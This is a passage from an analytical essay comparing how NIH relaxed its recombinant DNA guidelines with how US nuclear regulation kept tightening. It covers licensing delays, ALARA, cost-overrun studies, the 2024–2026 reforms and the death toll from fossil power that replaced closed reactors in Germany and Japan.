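NIH issued new guidelines 18 months after the Falmouth meeting. The advisory committee published a draft in September 1977, and Fredrickson held hearings on it that December. In July 1978 NIH published a second proposal, which filled 136 pages of the *Federal Register*, and mailed it to more than 2,500 people. NIH received 170 responses, held another hearing in September and issued the final version on 22 December 1978.

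NIH lowered the required containment for most experiments and exempted the safest classes. The new guidelines suggested that the burden of proof should fall on whoever wanted special precautions, the reverse of the strong precautionary principle. At the same time, NIH gave outsiders a larger role. It expanded the advisory committee to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about subjects such as law, public attitudes or the environment. Each university's safety committee had to include at least two people from outside the university to represent the surrounding community.

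Talbot thinks the most important change was probably the new revision procedure, which worked as follows.

1. Anyone could send NIH a proposed change.
2. NIH published it for comment at least 30 days before the advisory committee's next regular meeting.
3. The committee discussed the proposal and the comments in public, then voted on a recommendation.
4. A senior NIH official made the final decision and published it.

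NIH used this procedure to change the guidelines about every three months until at least August 1982. It exempted more experiments, lowered containment further and dropped many requirements for prior approval. By about 1982 it had left most of the remaining oversight to local institutions.

Because NIH could use the same procedure to tighten the rules again, each loosening was less of a gamble.

### The race to clone insulin

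The race to make human insulin shows how the rules affected working scientists. Diabetics then used animal insulin, and NIH expected a shortage. Howard Goodman's group at UCSF and Walter Gilbert's at Harvard both tried to clone the natural human gene, which required a P4 laboratory. Cambridge had banned P4 work, and Gilbert feared that the city's rules would delay him, so he took important experiments to Porton Down.

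Goodman's group got into trouble while it was still practising with rat genes. In January 1977 Axel Ullrich, a young researcher there, began cloning the rat insulin gene with a plasmid called pBR322. He thought NIH had cleared the plasmid for use, but NIH had only approved it, not yet certified it. The group discovered the mistake on 4 February but kept working with the clones into March before eventually destroying them. It then published a paper describing the experiment with a different plasmid, which NIH had certified only three weeks before the work was finished. Some people suspected that the group had not done the experiment as described.

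Nobody reported any harm from the breach, and complicated rules make it easy to confuse "approved" with "certified". Carrying on after discovering the mistake is harder to excuse. An observer who spent time in Boyer's laboratory during the race reported that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". NIH could enforce its rules when it chose to. It restricted the grants of Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles after he tried an unauthorised gene treatment on two patients in 1980. But the UCSF case came to light through rumours, which are an unreliable way to find violations.

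Boyer, who had founded the company Genentech with the investor Robert Swanson in April 1976, did not want to work in a P4 laboratory. So in February 1977 he arranged for chemists at the City of Hope hospital in southern California to build an insulin gene from scratch. The guidelines put strict controls on natural animal DNA because it might contain unknown and dangerous fragments. They did not cover a synthetic gene, which contained only what the chemists had put there. Arthur Riggs, one of the City of Hope scientists, said later that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan".

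Genentech tried the method on a simpler hormone, somatostatin, and announced its success in December 1977. In September 1978 its scientists and their partners put the artificial insulin gene into bacteria and produced insulin. The drug company Eli Lilly signed a contract with Genentech soon afterwards.

Boyer avoided the restrictions by avoiding the hazard they were meant to control, which is roughly what a regulator should hope for. The rule may even have improved the technology, since the City of Hope patents became fundamental to the biotechnology industry. It still put people who needed the natural gene at a disadvantage.

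### What the caution cost

The best-known estimate, by LeRoy Walters in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, is that Asilomar and the NIH advisory committee set research back by two or three years at most. This is an informed opinion rather than a measurement. Walters, a bioethicist at Georgetown University, served three terms on the committee and so had helped to run the system he was judging.

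Insulin provides a rough check on Walters's range. The guidelines had been in force for 26 months when Genentech's bacteria made the hormone, so they cannot have delayed it by more than that. The actual delay was surely shorter, because the science itself would have taken some of that time. The earlier pause may have added to the delay, but Walters's range looks about right as an upper limit. Diabetics had animal insulin in the meantime, which limited the harm from any delay.

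Besides causing delay, the rules took up time and money. Fredrickson estimated that he spent at least half his working time on recombinant DNA from 1976 to 1978. A new European laboratory in Heidelberg built a special containment building, which the 1975 plan estimated would cost about 5 million German marks (some $2 million) to build and 2.3 million marks a year to run. Builders finished it in November 1977, and regulators then relaxed the rules. By November 1980 nobody had asked to use it for P4 work. Scientists crowded into it for less dangerous experiments, so the money was not wasted, but they no longer needed much of what made the building expensive.

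Walters blames the lack of a revision procedure more than the strictness of the first rules. Without an agreed way to change the 1976 guidelines, he writes, a proposal to relax them could look like an attempt to break them. He adds that an activist health secretary and the threat of a new regulatory agency may also have slowed NIH down. The dates fit his account. After Falmouth, NIH took 18 months to act on what the experts had agreed, but once it had a procedure, it made changes about every three months. This comparison slightly overstates the procedure's effect, because the later changes were smaller and the political dispute had eased.

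### Needless, prudent or too narrow?

Some of the people who had raised the alarm came to regret how long it lasted. Singer, who had co-signed the 1973 letter to the National Academy, worried by the start of 1979 that the advisory committee was turning into a "ponderous" regulator. In 1980 and 1981 several of the Asilomar organisers wanted to abolish the committee and make the guidelines voluntary. Fredrickson kept the committee but relaxed the rules further.

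They were right that the danger had not materialised. By 1983, when Talbot wrote, scientists had made millions of recombinant clones in thousands of laboratories without any demonstrated harm. That record alone might have reflected good containment, but it became much more convincing as NIH removed the precautions and still no harm followed. The fears about recombinant DNA were unfounded for the experiments that most biologists were doing with K-12.

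Yet the caution may have been sensible when the scientists adopted it. Walters points out that nobody in 1973 or 1975 had a firm basis for estimating the harm, while everyone knew that viruses and microbes could injure laboratory workers. He also thinks the scientists earned public trust by raising the question before anyone was hurt, and contrasts them with the officials who gave false reassurance about the blood supply early in the AIDS epidemic. Marking the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, the microbiologists Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) wrote that the fears "appear to have been greatly overstated" but called the guidelines a remarkable success. Those two judgments are consistent because NIH could adjust the rules as it learned.

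The dates suggest that strict containment was defensible given what people knew in 1976, though NIH could perhaps have stopped at the Asilomar levels. From mid-1977 until the end of 1978, the rules seem to have been stricter than the evidence supported. Miscalibrating a rule for 18 months is a fairly minor mistake if somebody then corrects it.

Several historians writing in 2025 complain instead that the debate was too narrow. Brandt (2025), in *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, traces arguments about cloning people and redesigning human heredity back to the 1960s, and argues that Asilomar reduced them to a question of laboratory safety. The organisers did this deliberately. At the opening session Baltimore ruled out discussion of human genetic engineering and military uses. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist, but left him out when he proposed to talk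 about eugenics and who should control research. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, notes that Matthew Meselson was also absent. Meselson, a molecular biologist, campaigned against biological weapons and would have understood that threat better than most.

The agenda also left out financial interests. Stanford had applied for a patent on the technique in November 1974, three months before the conference. Berg knew and worried that publicity about the application would derail the safety discussion. Most participants apparently did not know. This omission is the most troubling because the scientists were writing rules for their own work, and the public was entitled to know who stood to profit.

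The organisers had a better case for leaving out the other subjects. No containment level could have settled whether it is right to alter human genes, and a government building a weapon would not have followed grant conditions. The organisers asked a question that experiments could answer, so NIH was able to relax the rules when the results came in. A conference on the whole future of genetics might have produced no rules, or rules that could not be relaxed on the basis of evidence.

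But the wider questions did not go away. Brandt describes how recombinant DNA, cloning, embryo research and test-tube babies merged into one fierce public argument in West Germany in the 1980s. Molecular biologists protested that critics were confusing separate subjects and indulging in fantasy, although some of the fantasies had come from eminent scientists twenty years earlier. West Germany passed a strict law on genetic engineering in 1990, long after American regulators had stopped worrying about *E. coli*.

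## Requirements that kept tightening: nuclear power in the United States

American nuclear regulators kept adding requirements during the same few years in which NIH wrote and then relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA. They had begun around 1970, long before the accident at Three Mile Island, and they applied many of the new requirements to plants that utilities were already building.

### Two licences for one plant

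A utility needed two licences from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power until the NRC took over regulation in 1975. The process went roughly as follows.

1. The utility applied for a construction permit and submitted a preliminary report on the plant's safety. It did not have to finish the design first.
2. The agency's staff reviewed the report and often asked for changes. A committee of independent experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, gave its own opinion, and opponents could object at a public hearing.
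3. The utility started building. Before it finished, it applied for an operating licence and submitted a final safety report.
4. The staff reviewed the plant again, and opponents had another chance to object.

Years passed between the two licences, and requirements could change, so a utility might have to redesign a system after pouring the concrete around it. Utilities made this worse by starting work with incomplete designs. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022), a statistical study of American reactor licensing, notes that critics have widely blamed this habit for delays and overruns.

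In November 1970 the AEC's staff began publishing regulatory guides on how applicants could satisfy the rules. The guides were not binding, but a utility that followed them had a better chance of a quick and favourable review. The staff issued 36 new guides on design or construction in 1973 and revised 30 in 1978. Some early guides may only have explained existing rules, so these counts probably overstate how much was new.

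### Calvert Cliffs

Local opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland sued the AEC over the National Environmental Policy Act, a new law that made federal agencies assess the environmental effects of their decisions. In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled for the opponents. The AEC now had to write its own environmental impact statement for a plant instead of relying on the utility's, and to consider more than radiation. It chose not to appeal, and reactor licensing stopped for 18 months.

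Benson compared the average review times, in months, of plants on either side of the ruling.

| Stage at the time of the ruling | Construction permit | Operating licence |
|---|---|---|
| Agency had already issued the licence | 14 | 21 |
| Application under review | 40 | 46 |
| Utility had not yet applied | 33 | 82 |

The ruling cannot explain all of this. Review times for construction permits had already started to rise in the late 1960s. They fell a little once utilities knew what the court required, but reviews for operating licences kept getting longer until the 1980s, which environmental paperwork alone cannot explain. Utilities were usually still building during the operating licence review, so finished plants did not sit waiting for the full 82 months.

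Opponents of nuclear plants seldom won their arguments at construction-permit hearings. Linda Cohen, who studied the hearings in 1979, found that officials rejected or set aside 89 of 103 objections about the substance of a case. Yet hearings took about 11 months longer when opponents questioned whether a plant could prevent or contain an accident, and about 6 months longer when they challenged the environmental review. Procedural manoeuvres made no measurable difference, so Cohen concluded that the delays came mostly from regulators' uncertainty about safety. That seems right, but plants with real safety problems probably drew more safety objections, so the objections themselves may have caused less of the delay than these figures suggest.

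State politics also played a part. In operating-licence cases that began after the ruling, states with more liberal policies filed many more documents, a pattern Benson did not find in earlier cases. An increase of one standard deviation in a state's filings was associated with a review about 9% longer, a modest effect compared with the fourfold increase in average review length.

### Emergency cooling and backfitting

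An emergency core cooling system keeps a reactor's core cool when an accident cuts off the normal flow of water. In January 1972, after the Union of Concerned Scientists publicly criticised these systems, the AEC opened hearings on whether they would work. The hearings lasted 18 months and produced more than 20,000 pages of testimony. Three states, several utilities, the four big reactor manufacturers and an alliance of sixty campaign groups took part. Activists accused the AEC of hiding its engineers' doubts and intimidating staff who disagreed. The national press followed the story, and the damage to the AEC's reputation helped persuade Congress to break up the agency.

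The AEC then adopted new emergency cooling criteria and applied them to reactors that already had licences. This was an early and prominent case of backfitting and, according to Benson, a rare step for a major requirement.

The argument for backfitting, or applying new requirements to existing plants, is that reactors run for decades, so a rule that covers only new plants leaves people living beside the oldest designs without its protection. But a change that costs little during design can cost far more once workers have to remove finished work, and the safety gain is no larger. Some backfits will therefore fail a cost-benefit test that the same requirement would pass in a new plant. Investors also have to allow for future requirements.

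### After Three Mile Island

At Three Mile Island a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The emergency cooling system started, but the operators misread what was happening and reduced its flow. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe and paid much less attention to small leaks and confused operators. So the rules at the time were probably too strict in some respects and too loose in others.

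The NRC stopped issuing licences until February 1980 while its staff investigated the accident and reviewed the regulations. It then required better training, instruments and control rooms, as well as workable plans for evacuating the surrounding area. States and counties could now obstruct a plant by refusing to help with its evacuation plan. Suffolk County, for example, fought the Shoreham plant, arguing that nobody could evacuate Long Island.

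These demands reached utilities when interest rates were high, forecasts of electricity demand were falling, and construction costs were already far over budget. Utilities abandoned many half-built reactors and proposed no new ones in the 1980s. The accident surely hurt the industry, but the industry was already struggling.

In 1985 the NRC adopted a rule to restrain its own backfitting. Its staff had to show that a new requirement would substantially improve safety and that the improvement justified the cost. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 1987 because it seemed to let the NRC consider cost even when deciding the minimum level of safety the law required. The NRC reissued the rule in 1988 with an exception for that minimum. This was a sensible revision procedure, but by then utilities had finished or cancelled most of the plants that might have benefited.

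### A radiation rule with no obvious stopping point

The rules on routine radiation had a different way of tightening, which did not depend on the NRC writing anything new. They rest on the linear no-threshold model, which estimates the cancer risk from a dose of radiation as

excess risk = slope × dose.

"Linear" means that half the dose carries half the risk. "No threshold" means that no dose is too small to carry any.

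Someone who lived near a nuclear plant and received 25 millirem a year for 70 years would receive 1.75 rem in total. (A rem is the American unit of radiation dose, and a millirem is a thousandth of one.) The NRC's recent estimates imply about 0.0005 fatal cancers per rem, so the excess risk is about 9 in 10,000 (0.0005 × 1.75 = 0.000875). Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) gives the NRC's own figure for this exposure as 0.09 cases per 100 people. About 20 in every 100 Americans die of solid cancers anyway.

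Since 1971, American regulators have also told operators to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", a principle known as ALARA. Operators must keep trying to reduce doses even when they are already below the legal limit (Pappas 2026, *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*).

Under the linear model, every reduction in dose prevents some expected harm, even when the dose is already tiny. The word "reasonably" is therefore the only limit on how far an operator must go. That limit could be made precise by putting a dollar value on preventing a death. At $10 million per death and 0.0005 deaths per rem, avoiding one rem is worth $5,000, so a plant should not spend $50,000 to do it. The NRC publishes a dollar value for this purpose, but in 2026 it reported that the industry's own benchmarks vary widely and are generally much higher, and that operators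 had often applied the agency's standards "without a reasonable stopping point". Operators could face a penalty for spending too little, but no rule stopped them from spending too much.

### Is the linear model right?

The best evidence for the model comes from survivors of the atomic bombs dropped on Japan. At doses above about 10 rem, their risk of solid cancers rises in proportion to dose. Below that, ordinary variation in cancer rates hides any effect. Two large studies of radiation workers are examining these lower doses, and their results so far support a linear relationship for some cancers. The NRC also cites a 2020 analysis which concluded that any threshold would be no higher than 1 rem, a fifth of what American law lets a radiation worker receive in a year.

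There is also a plausible biological argument for a straight line. A threshold would exist only if cells repaired all the damage from small doses, or if a single track of radiation could not cause any, and most specialists doubt both.

Critics reply that cells do repair DNA and may adapt to low doses, so a dose spread over decades should do less harm than the same dose from a bomb. Most official bodies partly accept this and assume less risk per unit of dose at low doses. At very low doses, the margin of error for the estimated risk also includes zero. Some critics go further and argue that a little radiation is good for people, an idea that three petitions to the NRC relied on in 2015. The NRC rejected the petitions in 2021 because it found no compelling evidence for the idea and no authoritative scientific body supported using it in regulation.

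Direct evidence is unlikely to show whether the doses people receive from nuclear plants cause cancer. To detect a rise in cancer deaths from 20% to 20.09% by the usual statistical standards, researchers would need to follow more than three million exposed people and as many unexposed people until they died. Even then, a tiny difference in smoking between the two groups could outweigh any effect of the radiation. Radiation regulators have never had an experiment like the one available to the biologists who worried about recombinant DNA, who could test a hybrid virus in cells and get an answer in two years. This made it harder for the regulators to justify relaxing their requirements.

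The linear model remains the most reasonable default. The case for a threshold high enough to matter to radiation workers is weak. For people living near a plant, the model may overstate the risk, but its estimate is already small. In practice, it matters less whether that risk is 9 in 10,000 or zero than how much to spend on reducing it.

### How much did regulation add to the cost?

Plants that utilities began after 1970 cost, on average, 241% more than planned, even without counting interest. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, examined the construction costs of 107 American plants. Engineers usually expect the cost of a technology to fall as firms gain experience, and they describe this with a learning rate. If x is the total capacity built so far and cost is proportional to x⁻ᵇ, then

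learning rate = 100 × (1 − 2⁻ᵇ) per cent.

The learning rate is the percentage by which cost falls each time total capacity doubles. Guidelines for estimating the cost of new reactors assume rates such as 6%. The rate calculated from the American record is −115%, meaning each doubling multiplied the cost by 2.15. At that rate, a plant would cost almost ten times as much after three doublings.

Eash-Gates and colleagues found that costs rose for each of the four standard designs that American utilities had built in large numbers, so mixing different types of reactor does not explain the increase. For three of the designs, the first plant was the cheapest. But a learning rate shows only that cost and experience rose together. Regulation, wages and construction practices all changed over the same years, and the learning rate cannot show which of them was responsible.

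To narrow down the causes, they split the cost of a standard Westinghouse plant into 61 accounts and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs made up 72% of the increase. These include engineering, supervision, temporary buildings and payroll taxes, but not the materials, labour and equipment that go into the plant itself. The reactor design stayed the same, so utilities were paying far more to plan and supervise much the same plant.

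That pattern fits a regulatory explanation, since new rules create work for engineers and inspectors, but it also fits bad management. When the Department of Energy last updated the cost database, in 1988, it blamed several causes, including multiplying safety rules, constant redesign, rework, managers preoccupied with inspections, and low morale. Many of these were reactions to regulation, but a well-run project might have responded at lower cost.

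Evidence from building sites is also mixed. The amount of steel and concrete that workers installed per hour fell five to six times faster in nuclear construction than in construction generally, and it dropped sharply between 1979 and 1980, just after the Three Mile Island accident. The timing suggests that the NRC's response to the accident slowed the work. According to interviews, however, workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because of poor management. In one survey of six plants, missing tools and materials alone accounted for 27% of the wasted time, and safety rules did little to cause those shortages.

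Eash-Gates and colleagues estimated the share of cost increases due to safety rules for only one part of the plant, the containment building, a steel and concrete shell that holds in radioactive material during an accident. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and they attributed roughly 30% of the increase to safety staff and procedures interfering with construction. If the cost had risen from 100 to 200, for example, it would still have reached about 170 without that interference.

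The 30% applies to the containment building, not to whole plants. The building's direct cost was only 3% to 4% of the total in 1976 and 1987. Most of the increase in that cost came after 1987, when Westinghouse changed the design. The new design cools itself without operators or pumps in an emergency, but it needs a much thicker steel shell. Eash-Gates and colleagues count the redesign as research and development, although safety was one of its aims, and they do the same with some of the extra quality control that followed NRC rules. So the 30% probably understates how much safety rules added to the building's cost, by an amount nobody has measured.

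In 1981 the energy analyst Charles Komanoff argued that regulation caused most of the rise in nuclear plant costs in the 1970s, but that the extra money paid for safety improvements. In his account, operators discovered more faults as the number of reactors grew, and regulators tried to make each plant safer so that the total risk would not grow with the industry. Jonathan Koomey and Nathan Hultman later found that costs rose both before and after Three Mile Island, so the accident probably does not explain the whole increase.

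Comparing countries might separate the effect of the technology from the effect of how a government regulates it. In 2016 Jessica Lovering and two colleagues collected costs from seven countries and found that the steep American increase was unusual. Costs rose more gently in several other countries and fell in South Korea. Koomey, Hultman and Arnulf Grubler objected that the comparison included early demonstration reactors, which can distort a trend, and left out interest during construction. That omission, which Eash-Gates and colleagues also make, matters a great deal for judging regulation, because much of the cost of a delay is the interest a utility pays while it waits.

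China builds reactors much faster than the United States and reports far lower costs, but its figures cannot show how much American utilities would save under looser rules. Eash-Gates and colleagues point out that independently verified cost data from China, Japan and South Korea are largely missing. Even if the Chinese figures are accurate, they also reflect cheaper labour, state financing and a steady programme of similar plants.

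The constant redesign of unfinished plants looks like a much better explanation for the overruns than the linear model and ALARA. Some people blame those two for most of the cost, but the evidence is thin. The most expensive disputes of the 1970s were about accidents and construction quality, and Cohen found that objections about routine radiation had no measurable effect on how long a permit took. The linear model does have influence beyond ALARA, because it also affects estimates of how many people an accident would kill.

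Together, these studies make it likely that regulation was a major cause of rising costs in the 1970s and early 1980s. They do not support any single percentage for regulation's share of the increase in the cost of a whole plant.

### Were the plants any safer?

The extra cost might have been worthwhile if it prevented accidents, but serious accidents are too rare for us to tell whether it did. American power reactors have run for about 4,500 reactor-years since 1979 without another meltdown. From that record, we can be fairly confident that the annual risk of a meltdown is below about 1 in 1,500 per reactor, but we can't tell whether it is 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 200,000.

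Benson therefore used smaller incidents. Operators must report events such as unplanned shutdowns, failures of safety equipment and radioactive releases above the legal limits. The study covers 115 reactors from 1984, when the NRC standardised the reporting rules, to 2020. It compares reactors of similar age and size in the same year, and allows for the experience of the firms that built them and for state politics.

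A 1% longer review for the operating licence was associated with about 0.4% fewer reported incidents. The average review grew from 21 months to 82, or 3.9 times as long, which would correspond to 42% fewer reported incidents (3.9⁻⁰·⁴ = 0.58). Alternative versions of the calculation gave reductions of 0.27% to 0.51% for each 1%, so the result does not depend on one choice of method.

Benson says that this does not establish cause. Reactors did not receive long reviews at random. A utility with careful managers might have taken longer over its application and then also run the plant better. The opposite bias is also possible. A badly built plant might have attracted a long review and still had more incidents afterwards, which would hide some of the benefit of scrutiny.

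Other results in the same study make the benefit look less certain. The length of construction permit reviews, the number of documents that states filed, and the number of times a utility had to amend its safety reports had no apparent relationship with later incidents. Reactors that started up later were no safer than older ones, although utilities had built them under stricter rules. Backfitting might explain this if it brought the older plants up to the same standard.

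The largest improvement came after licensing. The typical reactor reported 97% fewer incidents in 2020 than in 1984. The time it took to license a reactor can't explain that drop, because its licensing history didn't change over the period. Operators learned from experience and from each other, and inspectors kept watching them. This suggests that attention to how people ran the plants did more for safety than another year of review before the plants opened, though we can't tell from the incident counts how much of the improvement was due to the NRC.

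The requirements probably improved safety somewhat, and they certainly caused delays. I would not call them a false alarm, since Three Mile Island showed that the hazard was real. The weakest part of the system was applying changing requirements to half-built plants, which raised the cost of every improvement, whether or not it was worth making.

### The reforms of 2024 to 2026

Congress and the president have since pushed the NRC to move faster. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 cut licensing fees for developers of advanced reactors and required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. In May 2025 President Donald Trump went much further with Executive Order 14300. He ordered a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations and set a goal of raising nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. He also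 told the NRC to reconsider the linear model and ALARA.

The main changes had reached these stages by late 2026.

| Change | Stage |
|---|---|
| Simpler licensing for very small reactors | Proposed in May 2026 |
| Replacement of ALARA | Proposed in July 2026, with comments due by 31 August |
| Overhaul of reactor licensing | Proposed in July 2026 |
| Use of government test data in applications | Final rule announced in October 2026 |
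| Narrower reviews by the safeguards committee | Direct final rule announced in November 2026 |

In its radiation proposal, the NRC kept the linear model because it found no scientifically supported alternative that was ready for use. It also kept the main dose limits of 5 rem a year for workers and 100 millirem for the public. But the proposal would replace ALARA with a list of precautions that operators must take as doses pass certain levels. Workers could receive up to twice the annual limit in one year if their five-year average stayed below that limit. The threshold for radioactive releases would rise from 10 millirem a year to 25.

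Fixed levels would give operators the stopping point that ALARA lacked. Nicole Martinez, a health physicist at Clemson University, told Nuclear News that she supports the graded approach but thinks the NRC should not extend the annual limit without considering a worker's lifetime dose. She also worries that employers might reward workers for accepting higher doses.

The NRC expects savings of only about $9.5 million a year for the whole industry. Even if power reactors got all of it, that would be roughly $100,000 each. The estimate leaves out benefits that the NRC could not quantify, and McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power*, reports that NRC chairman Ho Nieh expects developers of new, smaller reactors to gain more than existing plants. Still, the figure is hard to reconcile with the claim that ALARA made nuclear power unaffordable.

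The NRC had defended ALARA in 2021, when it rejected the petitions against the linear model. It now explains its new position by citing its experience of inconsistent enforcement, but the science has hardly changed in five years, and the obvious reason is the executive order. Unlike NIH, which loosened its guidelines after experts reviewed the evidence on *E. coli*, the NRC is loosening its own because a president wants more reactors. That does not make the proposal wrong, but a later president could reverse it just as easily.

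The licensing proposal could matter more for cost. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page document that may be the most consequential change to reactor licensing in a generation. The narrower rule on test data lets a company rely on results from reactors that the Energy Department or the Department of War has already authorised and tested. The company must still identify any difference in design, site or hazards that could affect safety (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). The rule seems a sensible way to avoid repeating work.

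The November rule narrows the job of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), the committee will concentrate on important safety issues, including those raised by "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. This should save time on familiar designs. But the reactor at Three Mile Island was fairly conventional, and a stuck valve and confused operators still turned a routine fault into a partial meltdown.

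## What replaced nuclear power when reactors were closed or never built

When a government closes a reactor or a utility gives up on building one, power companies usually burn more coal or gas to meet demand. The pollution kills people, but these deaths rarely make the news because there is no accident to report. Economists have tried to measure the risk from this switch after the two worst nuclear accidents.

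In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and burned, and the wind carried radioactive fallout across much of Europe. In March 2011 a tsunami hit the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Harm from the response to such accidents can build up.

1. An accident frightens voters, often in countries where it did not happen.
2. Politicians close reactors or make new ones harder to build.
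3. Nuclear output falls, or never grows as planned.
4. Utilities burn more fossil fuel, import power or raise prices.
5. More people die from dirty air or cold homes, and carbon dioxide emissions rise.

A nuclear accident leads to more air pollution from coal only if utilities drop reactors they would otherwise have kept or built, and coal rather than a source such as wind replaces the lost power.

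### A rough calculation

For air pollution and accidents, a simple estimate is

extra deaths = lost output × (substitute's deaths per TWh − nuclear power's deaths per TWh).

Our World in Data's *Death rates per unit of electricity production* (2020) gives about 24.6 deaths per terawatt-hour (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours) for coal, 2.8 for gas and 0.03 for nuclear power. The nuclear rate includes deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima.

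Germany lost an average of 53.2 TWh of nuclear power a year by closing reactors after Fukushima, according to *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020). At 24.6 deaths per TWh for coal and 0.03 for nuclear, replacing all of that power with coal would have caused about 1,300 extra deaths a year, compared with about 150 if gas had replaced it all.

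Most of the actual replacement power came from coal. Figures in Winters's *The Unintended Consequences of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* imply that coal plants produced an extra 34.6 TWh a year and gas plants about 8, while net imports rose by 10.2. At the same death rates per TWh, the extra coal and gas power would kill about 870 people a year, not counting deaths from generating the imported power.

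This is only a rough guide, because Our World in Data takes its fossil fuel death rates from a 2007 study, and a plant's actual rate depends on its filters and how many people live downwind.

### Germany after Fukushima

Germans had protested against nuclear plants since the 1970s, and fallout from Chernobyl strengthened the opposition. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens that took office in 1998 negotiated a plan to close every reactor by 2022. Angela Merkel's government then pushed the last closure back into the 2030s. After Fukushima, about 250,000 people protested, and the government took eight older reactors offline. By May 2011 it had restored the 2022 deadline, and the eight reactors never restarted.

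The safety and economics of German reactors had not changed that March. The decision to close reactors was political, which makes the closures a fairly good natural experiment.

Jarvis and colleagues studied 2010 to 2017, when Germany closed ten of its seventeen reactors. They trained a machine-learning model to predict each power plant's hourly output from demand, weather, fuel prices and other conditions. Then they ran the model with and without the closures and compared the results.

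The closures added an estimated 36.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, raising power plants' emissions by 13%. By the same estimates, the extra air pollution killed more than 1,100 people a year, and the closures cost about $12 billion a year in total, including $8.7 billion for the deaths and $1.8 billion for climate damage.

The number of deaths is the weakest part of the estimate, because Jarvis and colleagues calculated it by multiplying extra emissions by earlier estimates of the harm from each plant's pollution, rather than by counting deaths. They also used a second method, based on readings from air pollution monitors, that included only people living within 20 kilometres of a fossil fuel plant. This gave a lower cost for the deaths of $4.3 billion a year, or about 540 deaths at the same value per life. The published version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), gives a total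 cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year.

Campaigners use much larger numbers. Núñez-Mujica, Pineda and colleagues (2026), in *The German Nuclear Phase-Out*, attribute 24,000 premature deaths and 950 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to the loss of 800 TWh of nuclear power by March 2026. The carbon dioxide figure works out at 1.2 tonnes per megawatt-hour, against about 0.7 in the 2020 study. It could be right only if nearly all the lost nuclear power would have displaced the dirtiest coal.

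### Japan after Fukushima

Japan shut down all its reactors within 14 months of the Fukushima accident. Nuclear power had supplied over 30% of its electricity, and in four years the fossil fuel share rose from 62% to 88%. Utilities had to import the extra fuel, and regulators let them pass the cost on to customers.

In *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) asked whether the higher prices killed people by making it expensive to keep warm. Most Japanese homes use electric heating. Between January 2011 and December 2014, household electricity prices rose by 38% in the Tokyo region, which had relied heavily on nuclear power, but by only 15% in Chugoku, which had hardly used it. Because prices rose unevenly, the researchers could compare places and months.

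The study used monthly data from 21 large cities from 2007 to 2014. A 10% price increase reduced household electricity use by about 3%. Freezing weather also raised the death rate more when electricity prices were higher. In these cities, higher prices accounted for about 320 of the 1,683 deaths from freezing weather each year, or 1,280 over four years. Neidell and colleagues extrapolate this to more than 4,500 deaths across Japan.

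That last step is the main weakness. The 21 cities hold 28% of the population, and the national figure assumes that everyone else has similar weather and responds to prices in the same way. Another weakness is that the link between prices and deaths was clear only below freezing, which is rare in most of the cities. The Tokyo region averaged 43 hours below freezing a year, while Hokkaido in the far north had about 2,000. The result held without the two northern regions, but it then depended on very few cold hours.

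Some of the price increase would also have happened under any policy, because the accident had destroyed reactors and oil was expensive in those years. But the study did not count deaths from the extra air pollution, so the full toll of the shutdown could be higher than its estimate.

### Reactors that nobody built after Chernobyl

The harm from reactors that never existed is much harder to estimate. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) covers 34 countries that had built at least one reactor. After Chernobyl, yearly growth in operating reactors fell by an average of 0.301 per country. Multiplying that by 34 countries and 38 years gives 389 fewer reactors.

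They then used satellite readings from 2001 to 2020 to measure how the air changed when a new nuclear plant opened. In the estimate they relied on, haze over the nearest city fell by about a fifth. From this, they estimated that the cleaner air from each extra plant would save about 816,000 years of life, or about 318 million years for 389 plants.

The calculation mistakenly applies 816,000, a figure for a whole plant, to each of the 389 missing reactors, but many plants have several reactors. If the missing reactors had been built two to a plant, the total would halve to about 160 million. The calculation also counts the full saving for every missing plant, although the shortfall built up gradually and some plants would have opened only recently.

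Makarin and colleagues label the paper preliminary and warn readers not to take the estimate literally. They also cite a study of a large American nuclear plant that closed in 2012. Gas plants in the same state replaced its output. Gas is much less deadly than coal, so a reactor that was never built would have saved fewer lives in a country with plenty of gas.

### Comparing the deaths with those from the accidents

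Neidell and colleagues cite a projection that radiation from Fukushima will eventually kill 130 people. The evacuation had killed an estimated 1,232 by March 2015. It probably prevented some radiation deaths, but moving frail people out of hospitals and care homes is itself dangerous.

Estimates for Chernobyl vary more. The Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and the three worst-affected countries, projected up to 4,000 deaths among the people most exposed. Another projection is about 16,000 deaths across the whole of Europe up to 2065.

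| Response | Estimated harm from the response | Estimated deaths from the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Germany closes reactors | 540 to 1,100 deaths a year | Fukushima: 130 from radiation, 1,232 from the evacuation |
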